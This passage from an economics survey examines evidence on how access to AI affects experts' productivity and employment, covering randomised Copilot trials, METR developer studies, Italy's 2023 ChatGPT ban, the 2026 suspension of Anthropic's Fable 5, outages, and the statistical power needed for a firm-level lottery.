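Suppliers sometimes release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, 2026). Firms that have to wait make a good comparison group only if the order is unrelated to their prospects, but a supplier is likely to begin with large or trusted customers. An employer that gives licences to its staff in batches can avoid this problem by choosing the order at random.

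For safety reasons, Anthropic's models block or limit many requests in biology and cybersecurity, and researchers and security teams can apply for fuller access. Accepted applicants probably differ from rejected ones. The blocks may be more useful as a natural experiment because they depend on the subject of a question. Fable 5.2 passes many biology questions to a less capable model, so a biologist gets less help than an economist with the same subscription. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's filter to stop fewer harmless questions, biologists gained access that economists already had. A difference-in-differences study could compare the two groups before and after the change. It would probably detect changes in biologists' output long before any change in their jobs or pay.

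Governments can also restrict access to AI. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required a licence before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. If Anthropic had cut off only foreigners, the rule would have divided users by nationality, as a visa does. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly tell foreign customers from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Because no group kept access, researchers who study such a loss have to compare people who had used the models heavily with those who had used them less.

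Scarce computing capacity also affects what the experiments would find. In Garicano's model, workers and AI try to solve problems, and each solution has a fixed value. Suppose that a solution is worth $100, that AI working alone solves 60 per cent of problems and that a certain worker solves 50 per cent. If the worker passes the unsolved half to AI, the two together also solve 60 per cent, so their work is worth $60 per problem on average. Suppose too that helping with a problem takes a fifth of the computing capacity that AI needs to attempt one alone. Because only half of the problems need help, the worker uses a tenth as much capacity per problem as AI working alone.

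The worker's earnings depend on who else can claim part of the $60. If there are more problems than AI can handle, AI capacity is scarce and costs the $60 a unit it could earn alone, so the worker pays $6 for help and keeps $54. If there is more capacity than there are problems, capacity costs nothing, but AI can attempt every problem alone, so whoever owns the problems, such as a firm with the clients, can demand the whole $60 and the worker earns nothing.

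| Situation | Cost of one unit of capacity | Cost of one problem | Worker's pay per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce capacity | $60 | $0 | $54 |
| Plentiful capacity, AI works alone | $0 | $60 | $0 |
| Plentiful capacity, a person must take part | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| AI works alone, firms can create new problems for $20 each | $40 | $20 | $36 |

If a person has to take part in every case, as in radiology, workers keep the full value of the solutions. But pay becomes more equal, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has capable AI for free, and experts may lose the advantage their training gave them. In the last row, firms keep finding new work for AI until capacity is scarce again, which keeps the worker's pay up. Garicano's cost of new problems includes everything needed to turn a vague need into a task that AI can do and somebody can check. If that cost reached $60, firms would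 stop creating problems and the worker's pay would again fall to zero.

The model leaves out the cost of running AI, so the prices that suppliers charge today do not prove that capacity is scarce in Garicano's sense. Reports of chip shortages are better evidence. The Economic Innovation Group notes that the prices of computing equipment have been rising at the fastest pace since 1959, and it expects the time needed to build data centres to slow the replacement of workers. If capacity later becomes plentiful, experiments that depended on a shortage could turn out to be too optimistic about workers, because they would have measured the effect of AI while people were still worth employing to save computing capacity.

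## Randomised access to AI tools

The closest AI equivalent of a visa lottery is a trial that gives an AI tool to randomly chosen workers. Several large companies have run such trials on their own staff to find out whether a tool was worth buying. Most of these involve programmers, who started using AI early and whose code repositories record their work in detail.

### Trials at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting company Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. Copilot suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. The version of 2022 and 2023 did not carry out whole projects, so the trials tested a tool for experts rather than an additional worker.

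In September 2022 Microsoft randomly picked half of 1,746 developers, some individually and some in whole teams, and emailed them an invitation to sign up. In July 2023 Accenture invited 61 per cent of 320 developers in South-East Asia, offered them training and asked their managers to encourage them. The manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers in September and October 2023 but randomised the order, so some teams had the tool six weeks before others.

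Two weeks into the Microsoft trial, only 8.5 per cent of the invited developers had signed up for Copilot. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5 per cent, while almost nobody in the comparison group had the tool, a gap of about 42 percentage points. But ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot. Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, and let everyone use it. By January 2024, 76 per cent of the invited developers and 64 per cent of the others had adopted it, which reduced the gap to 12 points. At Accenture, just over 60 per cent of the invited group had adopted Copilot when the company opened access to everyone in December 2023.

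The main outcome is the number of pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. Each corresponds roughly to one completed task. The number varies a lot from week to week, and in a typical week only 37 per cent of the developers at Microsoft and 13 per cent at Accenture submitted any. The table gives the change in pull requests, with standard errors in brackets. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of each estimate.

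| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of being offered Copilot | +3.9% (3.8) | +9.4% (9.7) | not estimated |
| Effect of using Copilot | +27.4% (12.9) | +17.9% (18.7) | +54.0% (42.6) |

Cui and colleagues estimated the effect of being offered Copilot using only the weeks before the comparison group got access, the first 29 at Microsoft and the first 21 at Accenture. The pooled estimate for the two companies is 4.7 per cent, with an interval from about −2 to 12, so the offer alone had no clear effect. Dividing the Microsoft estimate by take-up gives an effect of 22 per cent among people who used Copilot because of the offer. The implied average take-up is only 18 per cent, because most invited developers ignored the tool until reminders went out.

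The table's estimate of the effect of using Copilot covers a longer period. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks when the gap in use between the two groups was larger, so the weeks around March 2023, when the gap at Microsoft was widest, count most. This cut the standard error for Microsoft from 22 to 13. They then averaged the estimates for the three companies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Microsoft received 64 per cent of the weight and the manufacturer only 6 per cent. The result is a 26 per cent increase in completed tasks, with an interval from about 6 to 46 per cent. This is good evidence that Copilot helped, but the interval is too wide to show precisely how much.

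The average leaves out an earlier trial, which Accenture began in April 2023 and abandoned after laying off 42 per cent of the participants. Nobody recorded which members of its comparison group used Copilot before October. If none did, the estimated effect is a 39 per cent fall, with a standard error of 37. Including this trial lowers the pooled gain to 21 per cent.

Cui and colleagues also compared developers who had adopted Copilot with those who had not yet done so, as a researcher without random assignment would have to. This comparison gave a gain of 8 per cent at Microsoft, where random assignment gave 27 per cent, and a gain of 53 per cent at Accenture, where random assignment gave 18 per cent. The confidence intervals are wide enough for chance to explain both gaps. But if the gaps are real, comparing users with non-users can bias the estimate in either direction, even among colleagues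 in one profession.

Recent recruits and junior staff at Microsoft adopted Copilot more often and gained more from it. This may help beginners, or it may lower the pay of people whose experience Copilot partly replaces. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved about 10 per cent more of the code, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17 per cent.

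### Free access for leading open-source developers

The trials were short because employers could not withhold the tools from the comparison group for long. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where most open-source programmers share their code, created a difference in access that lasted longer. When it put Copilot on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month, it gave the tool free to the maintainers of leading projects. GitHub ranked projects by a secret formula, and only maintainers whose project ranked above a cut-off qualified.

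Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, used the cut-off as a natural experiment. Leading maintainers differ from ordinary ones in many ways, but a maintainer whose project ranks just inside the cut-off should be much like one whose project ranks just outside it. The method, regression discontinuity, fits one line through the data on each side of the cut-off and measures the jump between the lines where they meet it:

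outcome = β₀ + β₁ × eligible + β₂ × rank + β₃ × (eligible × rank)

Rank is the distance from the cut-off, and "eligible" is 1 for developers inside it and 0 for the others. β₂ and β₃ let the outcome change gradually with rank, at a different rate on each side. β₁ is the jump at the cut-off, which is the effect of being offered free access. The method fails if developers can push themselves over the cut-off or if something else also changes there. Developers did not know the formula, so they could hardly aim for a rank, and Hoffmann and colleagues found no suspicious crowding just inside the cut-off.

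Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by 6.1 percentage points, from about 10 per cent. Take-up was low partly because GitHub did not tell developers that they qualified, so they had to apply to find out.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how developers divided their activity on GitHub. The share of coding, which includes adding code and starting new projects, rose by 5.4 percentage points, or 12 per cent. The share of project management, which includes sorting through users' problem reports and reviewing other people's code, fell by 10 points, or 25 per cent. Eligible developers also worked in projects with fewer collaborators, which the researchers attribute to Copilot answering questions that developers would otherwise have asked other people. The shift was greater among less experienced and less prominent developers. It peaked in the third quarter after the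 launch and then shrank, but was still visible after two years.

These effects are implausibly large. If Copilot is the only thing that changes at the cut-off, the whole effect must come from the 6.1 per cent of developers who used it because it was free. Even if all of them had done only project management and then stopped completely, the average share of project management would have fallen by 6.1 points, not 10. Allowing for sampling error, take-up could be as high as about 9 points, which is still too low. The results held up under other methods and other ranges of ranks, so there probably was a shift at the cut-off, but Copilot cannot account for all of it, and some other difference between the two groups probably contributed.

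Even a precise estimate would not show whether AI replaces programmers. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that coding and project management are substitutes, meaning that when coding becomes easier, a developer spends a smaller share of effort on managing. This describes how one person divides their work, and an employer might respond by hiring fewer managers, fewer programmers or neither. Many of the developers do this work as unpaid volunteers. The closest the study comes to measuring pay is a calculation that eligible developers tried programming languages whose users earn about $1,683 a year more, but the developers did not themselves receive that increase.

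A longer-term effect may matter more for experts. LaMontagne's *Beyond Productivity* reports that Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, warned that working alone could deprive beginners of mentoring. If so, Copilot may help juniors produce more now but slow their progress towards becoming experts.

### Experienced developers and a vanishing comparison group

A programmer who has spent years on one project knows much about it that an AI tool does not. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI still helps such programmers. The researchers, from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. They then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI,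 most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

The developers studied by Becker and colleagues expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. Surveys that ask workers or managers how much time AI saves them may therefore be misleading. The result does not contradict the trials at the three companies, where the least experienced developers gained most. The outcomes also differed, since those trials counted pull requests, which a programmer can increase by splitting work into smaller pieces, while Becker and colleagues timed tasks that the developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI.

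The slowdown is not certain because the study had so few developers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, puts the interval for the 19 per cent slowdown at −0.2 to 42 per cent, which just includes zero. METR's own interval is 2 to 39 per cent. The size of the slowdown also depends on the method of averaging. The typical task took 19 per cent longer, but the developers' total hours rose by 24 per cent, which would matter more to an employer who pays by the hour.

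In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low a measure of the time saved, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

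A firm that loses a visa lottery cannot get the visa, but a developer in an AI trial can leave or bring only tasks for which AI is not much use. More developers will do so as AI becomes more useful. Developers who run several AI agents at once also struggle to say how long each task took, because they work on something else while an agent is busy.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that adjusts an AI model, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This design solves the problem of refusals, but it measures what a better model adds and gives little evidence of how much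 programmers would produce without AI.

### Experts in other fields

Several trials have involved lawyers or law students. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes one that randomly assigned access to an AI assistant for reviewing debt-collection cases in which a creditor asks the court to rule against someone who has not responded to the lawsuit. The assistant highlights the relevant passages and cites its sources. Reviewers with the assistant were faster and more accurate, whereas earlier trials had mostly found gains in speed alone. In one earlier trial, 59 law students drafted documents much faster with GPT-4, but the quality hardly changed. In another, with 206 law students, AI that highlighted passages in legal complaints cut reading time by 30 per cent without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries saved no time. Even within one profession, the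 gain depends on how the tool presents its output.

The broadest trial covered office staff in many industries. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports on 66 large firms that gave Microsoft's AI assistant for email, meetings and documents to randomly chosen employees. Among 7,137 workers over six months, those who used it spent two hours a week less on email, about 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. The researchers detected no change in the number or type of tasks people did. Meetings and deadlines depend on colleagues, so one person with a new tool cannot rearrange them.

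Trials of agents, which complete work on their own, are rarer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers, who do not need the long training of lawyers or doctors. An AI agent handled suitable customer chats for 302 of the workers, who supervised it and answered the remaining chats themselves. The other 345 answered all their chats themselves. The trial lasted 17 days and covered about 681,000 chats, and the next day Alibaba gave the agent to everyone. The agent is closer to an additional worker than Copilot is, because it conducts the conversation and the human steps in when needed.

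### Why these trials do not settle substitution

Each trial compares workers, or one worker's tasks, inside organisations that decide on hiring for everyone together. A company with 1,000 programmers might give an AI tool to a random half of them. Suppose the tool works so well that the company stops replacing people who leave, and after a year each half has lost 25 programmers. AI has reduced employment by 5 per cent, but the comparison shows no effect. If the company had instead dismissed 50 programmers from the half without the tool, because they now produced less than their colleagues, the comparison would suggest that AI protects jobs.

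Accenture's layoffs illustrate the problem. They took place in the month the first trial started, so Copilot can hardly have caused them, and they hit the invited and comparison groups about equally. But if Copilot had led Accenture to cut staff a year later, those cuts would probably also have hit both groups equally. The visa lotteries avoid this problem because they randomise which employer gets the foreign expert.

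The effect on jobs also depends on η, so the gain in output does not settle the matter either. By the law-firm formula, extended to a change of this size, a 26 per cent rise in output per programmer multiplies the number of programmers by 1.26 raised to the power η − 1. The number of programmers therefore rises by 12 per cent if η is 1.5 and falls by 11 per cent if η is 0.5.

More pull requests may not mean more software to sell. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI for coding, though the firms did not adopt it at random. Programmers produced more code, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output or employment. With AI agents, the code took longer to review and needed more corrections. The extra review work could also distort a trial inside a company. If people with Copilot send more code for review to colleagues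 without it, those colleagues have less time for their own work, and the comparison exaggerates what the tool adds.

Pay can't change much in a few weeks, and sometimes the rules of the trial fix it. Alibaba paid workers the same rate for each chat suitable for the agent, whether or not the agent handled it. An employer that keeps such an agent for years might decide to pay less for supervising a chat than for conducting one. A few months is also too short for firms to shrink by hiring fewer graduates, which was the main way employers along the Czech border adjusted to foreign workers.

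### A lottery among firms

To find out whether AI replaces experts at a firm, someone would have to randomly assign access to AI among employers. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, come closest. They took 515 fast-growing start-ups and told a random group of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44 per cent more uses for it, mainly in product development and strategy. The experiment shows that firms can be randomised, but it varied knowledge about AI rather than access to it, since every start-up could buy the same systems.

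A lottery for access would need a supplier that cannot serve all its applicants, perhaps because it lacks computing capacity. Each firm would get one entry, whatever its size, which avoids the visa lotteries' problem with large employers. Winners would get the system for three years, including any new versions, and losers would wait. Researchers would then use payroll records to count experts and other staff separately in both groups, and to track wages, new hires and departures.

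The number of firms depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. With equal numbers of winners and losers, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × sd² ÷ (take-up × effect)²

where sd is the standard deviation of employment growth, measured in logarithms, and "effect" is the effect of AI on a firm that uses it because it won. The 1.96 is the usual standard for statistical significance: the estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all experiments would miss it through bad luck. Adding 0.84 standard errors gives an experiment an 80 per cent chance of success.

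Suppose that sd is 0.25, so that a firm whose staff grows 25 per cent faster than average is nothing unusual, and that AI changes employment by 3 per cent. If all winners and no losers use AI,

n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.0625 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,090

If the share of firms using AI differs by only 30 percentage points, about the same as the 0.3 extra immigrant graduates per win in the visa lotteries, the average difference between the groups shrinks to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 per cent, and

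n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.0625 ÷ (0.3 × 0.03)² ≈ 12,100

The number of firms needed is inversely proportional to the square of take-up, so if take-up falls to three-tenths of its original level, about 11 times as many firms are needed. The table gives the number needed in each group.

| True effect on employment | Take-up of 1 | Take-up of 0.6 | Take-up of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 390 | 1,090 | 4,360 |
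| 3% | 1,090 | 3,030 | 12,100 |
| 1% | 9,800 | 27,300 | 109,000 |

It is reasonable to aim to detect a 3 per cent effect. By the law-firm formula, a tool that makes each expert 10 per cent more productive raises the number of experts by 3 per cent if η is 1.3 and lowers it by 3 per cent if η is 0.7. The smallest effect that the experiment of Kim, Kim and Koning could have detected, if split evenly and with full take-up, is about 6 per cent, and only if employment in start-ups varied no more than assumed here. It almost certainly varies more, because a firm of ten grows by a tenth when it hires one person. If sd is 0.5, every number in the table quadruples.

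The 3 per cent effect must also apply to the workers being counted. If experts are a fifth of a firm's staff and AI changes only their number, a 3 per cent effect on experts is a 0.6 per cent effect on total staff. Detecting that would take about 27,000 firms in each group, even at full take-up. Counting experts alone avoids this problem, but their number fluctuates more from year to year than total staff does.

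If a firm's size, industry and past growth predict a fifth of the variation in its later growth, adjusting for them cuts the number of firms required by a fifth. Raising take-up helps much more. Researchers could admit only firms that do not use AI yet, or offer the lottery winners an engineer to install the system. Both choices change what the study measures, because firms without AI at the end of 2026 are unlike the rest, and an engineer may improve a firm's work in ways unrelated to AI.

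Calculating employment growth in logarithms would drop firms that close, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If AI keeps some firms from closing, the surviving winners would then no longer be comparable with the surviving losers. Dividing the change in staff by the average of the old and new staff numbers keeps closed firms in the data, with a growth rate of −2.

A lottery of this kind would show whether access to AI leads a firm to employ more or fewer experts, and how much its pay changes. If the winners grow by taking customers from the losers, the employment gap between them overstates the jobs that AI adds. Researchers would have to randomise access across whole markets to measure the overstatement.

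## Sudden loss of access to AI

When the cap on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, employers lost access to some foreign experts on a date they had not chosen. Sudden losses of access to AI provide similar natural experiments. Italy's data protection authority cut the country off from ChatGPT in 2023, Anthropic's customers lost access to the company's best model because of a US government order in June 2026, and technical failures interrupt AI services for a few hours at a time, many times a month.

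The 2004 cut reduced the number of new H-1B workers but let those already in the country keep working. A ban on an AI system takes it away from people already using it, which is more like removing every H-1B worker at once. Both bans also ended within a month.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority ruled that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored access on 28 April after addressing the authority's concerns. The dispute was unrelated to Italian programmers' performance, so researchers could compare them with programmers in nearby countries before and after the ban.

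Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published their first results while Italy's ban on ChatGPT was still in force. They followed more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that the Italians' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. They measured output by whether a developer published a release, a packaged version of a program for others to download, on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 per cent did so on an average day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. These users' total activity did not clearly change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation. Of the 16 estimates of the ban's effect in the main results, only the one for releases is statistically significant.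 At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one in 20 estimates would be statistically significant by chance even if the ban had no effect, so one in 16 is weak evidence that output halved.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They now studied over 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four before Good Friday. They also measured output more broadly, as whether a developer had done any productive work on GitHub that day, such as submitting or reviewing code. On this measure the ban had no clear overall effect, but Italian developers closed about a third fewer issues, the entries in which people report bugs or request changes.

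The new version also split developers by experience, using the year they opened their GitHub account. Those with accounts from before 2017 showed no systematic change. Among the others, the share who did productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of the changes these developers proposed. The result for accepted changes remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes waste beginners' time because beginners are slow to notice them, but they cannot rule out that the chatbot was just a distraction. However, account age is a crude measure of skill, and four days is a short time to judge a tool.

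Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and reached a different conclusion. Losing access to ChatGPT reduced developers' code contributions by 6.4 per cent and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4 per cent.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
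|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Days or weeks compared | Two working days before and after | Four working days before and after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure | Published a release that day | Did any productive work that day | Number of code contributions a week |
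| Effect of losing ChatGPT | Releases down by half | No clear change overall; less experienced developers do more | Contributions down by 6.4 per cent |

The papers' different measures explain some of their disagreement. A developer who works on more days but writes less each time looks more productive in the 2024 paper and less productive in the 2025 one. The two papers still contradict each other on beginners, since Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained the most output from ChatGPT. Their longer study period captures more of a programming project, but it also gives other events in Italy more time to affect the results. One finding suggests that this happened. After the ban ended, Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code an estimated 9.6 per cent more than in the weeks before it, whereas regaining the same tool should only have returned this activity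 to its old level.

None of these studies had data on who had used ChatGPT, so they measure only the effect of being denied access. Some users also got round the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and use of the anonymous network Tor both jumped in Italy. GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard remained available. If the ban made a fifth of developers stop using ChatGPT, the 6.4 per cent average drop implies that each of them contributed 32 per cent less, which seems like a large effect for the chatbot of early 2023.

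### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, it received a US government order that led it to switch off the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Businesses had no warning and no remedy under their contracts, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, so they could not have prepared for the loss. Access returned on 1 July.

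Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the 19 days as a natural experiment. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can add a line to a pull request naming the model used. Hua compared 297 developers who had opened a public pull request naming Fable 5 in the model's first three days with 8,908 who had used the older Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The outcome is the merge rate, the share of pull requests whose changes became part of the project within seven days.

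Hua measured how much the Fable 5 users' merge rate changed between the periods with and without the model, and compared this with the change among the other developers. The table shows the raw figures for the 297 developers. The first column of percentages counts only pull requests with a line crediting Claude, and the second counts all their pull requests.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Pull requests naming Fable 5 | All pull requests merged within a week |
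|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | None | 92.7% |
| 9 to 12 June | Available | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| 15 to 30 June | Suspended | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| 2 to 15 July | Available again | 26.9% | 90.5% |

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Take-up averaged about 54 points over the two periods with access, so the estimated effect per pull request that used Fable 5 was about 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

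### How much the null result rules out

During the suspension, 75 per cent of the group's pull requests named Opus 4.8. That model solved 69 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a test based on real software faults, compared with 80 per cent for Fable 5. Hua therefore measured the value of moving from a very good programming agent to a somewhat better one. Having an agent at all seems to matter more. Microsoft engineers who took up programming agents in January 2026 merged more pull requests than colleagues who never used them, and the gain had not faded by the end of April, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). Those engineers had chosen to use the agents, so some of the gain may reflect existing differences between them and their colleagues.

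Fable 5 also had little room to improve the merge rate. Since 92 per cent of pull requests were merged during the suspension, a perfect model could have added only 8 points. Hua's interval implies a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of about 4 points, equivalent to getting half of the unmerged pull requests merged. Hua also found no change in the share merged within one hour, which started from about 75 per cent. The interval for that estimate is wide, from −5.8 to +5.8 points.

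The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality or effort. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, submitters merged 95 per cent themselves, and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. The typical request was open for less than half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the submitter was satisfied. Someone who spent an extra hour correcting the weaker model's code before submitting it would still merge it, and the extra hour would not appear in the data. Hua cites a separate study of people working on set tasks, which found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time needed by about 8 per cent.

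Pull request counts don't fill the gap. The developers opened 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so the suspension did not visibly slow them below their earlier rate. They opened nearly ten a day during the three days with Fable 5, but Hua chose them because they had been active on those days, all of which were weekdays. Much of the jump would therefore have appeared without a new model. The comparison developers don't provide a useful baseline, because the way Hua sampled them made their counts fall throughout.

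Many of the pull requests also cannot be traced to a model. During the suspension, only 84 of the 253 active developers opened one that credited Claude, and such requests made up about 7 per cent of the group's total. Developers may have written the rest with a competitor's agent, with Claude after removing the line, or by hand. When Hua repeated the analysis on all pull requests, the effect was 0.5 points. But only 14 per cent of those requests named Fable 5 in its first three days, and 2 per cent after its return, so even a large benefit from the model would barely have changed the average.

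Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with new restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that subscribers could at first spend only half of their weekly allowance on the model. A new safety filter also flagged harmless programming requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released a new model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June. These changes may explain why use recovered to only 27 per cent, and they weaken the part of the estimate that depends on July.

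A placebo test indicates how noisy the data are. Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods when nobody had Fable 5. The estimate was −2.6 points, larger in magnitude than the estimated effect of Fable 5, though neither was statistically significant. The results are consistent with Fable 5 making no difference, and also with it saving users several hours a week. But they make it unlikely that losing the best model for 19 days left many more projects unfinished.

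### Outages

A single suspension may coincide with something else, such as a holiday or another company's new model. Outages are much shorter but more frequent, so these coincidences should largely average out. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of AI failures, lists 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and a day at 17 suppliers of AI models from January 2025 to October 2026. There were more than 30 a month, and they lasted under four hours on average.

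Wu used these outages to study people who write automatic trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records both when someone installs a new program and when an installed program trades, so Wu could check separately whether outages stopped people writing programs or stopped the programs running. About a third fewer operators than usual released a new trading program on the day of an eight-hour outage and again two days later, and the number rebounded on the third day. Programs already installed kept trading normally. Operators also released other kinds of programs at the usual rate, so a general slowdown on the blockchain is unlikely to explain the drop.

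The rebound suggests that the programmers postponed work rather than abandoning it. They must depend heavily on AI if a few hours without it delay releases for days, but Wu could not see which supplier anyone used or whether they switched to another. Outages may also not be entirely random. If systems fail most often when demand is heaviest, outages fall on days when programmers have a lot to release, and the estimates are too small. Wu's adjustments for the month and the day of the week remove only part of this bias.

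### Price cuts and new models

Access to AI also improves suddenly when a supplier releases a better model or lowers a price. Hua studied five such releases in 2026 by following 1,208 developers in the week before and the week after they switched to the new model. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), and they merged 2.4 per cent more pull requests a week than developers who did not switch (interval −4.9 to +10.2 per cent). The developers chose when to switch. They had also already merged about 95 per cent of their pull requests, so their merge rate had little room to rise.

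Price cuts are closer to the kind of change that the theory of labour demand describes, but as long as firms spend little on AI, even a large cut has a small effect on the number of experts they employ. Suppose σ is 3 for the tax firm, but AI makes up 1 per cent of its costs instead of 10. If the price of AI halves, the firm eventually employs about 2 per cent fewer experts if η is 1.5, and about 1.5 per cent more if η is 4. Researchers would struggle to distinguish such a small change from changes in hiring that have other causes.

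Researchers also need a comparison group that the price cut affects less. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) uses verified reviews on the website Trustpilot. Fake reviewers who use AI presumably post unverified reviews, since verified ones require proof of a purchase or other experience. The study covers over 13 million reviews of businesses from 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI repeatedly released models and lowered prices. The price of text sent to one version of GPT-3.5, for example, fell by three-quarters between March 2023 and January 2024. In the week after OpenAI's announcements, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones. This change came from releases of new models, not from price cuts. Although the study concerns reviews rather than work, it shows how researchers can find a comparison group even when a shock reaches everyone.

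A model release can amount to a price cut. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly to Fable 5 at a third of the cost. For a firm willing to switch suppliers, that was a large price cut, even though Anthropic had not changed its prices.

### Why jobs and pay do not respond

Suppose a company has 100 programmers, and losing Fable 5 slows each of them by 10 per cent for the 12 working days of the suspension. The company loses 120 days of work, about half of what one programmer does in a year. A new recruit would probably start after the model had returned, so the company lets a deadline slip or asks people to stay late. If losing the model leaves some staff with less to do, the company doesn't dismiss them. Salaries also stay the same, since most employers review them once a year.

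Employers hire with the next few years in mind, and a short ban barely changes what they expect AI to cost over that time. The 2004 cut in the visa cap, by contrast, had no end date, so employers had reason to change whom they recruited. After a three-week ban, employment would remain flat whether AI was a substitute for programmers or a complement to them, so employment data could not distinguish the two. A ban might still affect hiring if employers learned from it that they could lose AI overnight and kept more staff as insurance. But a difference-in-differences study would miss this effect, because firms in the comparison group would learn the same lesson from the news and the effect would last after access returned.

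People who lose one AI system also turn to another before they turn to a human. Fable 5's users went back to Opus 4.8, and Italians still had Copilot. To find out whether AI has taken work from experts, researchers would have to see what clients do when they have no comparable system. None of these studies looked at freelance work, where a short loss of access would be most likely to have a visible effect because clients hire by the project and could commission a person within days.

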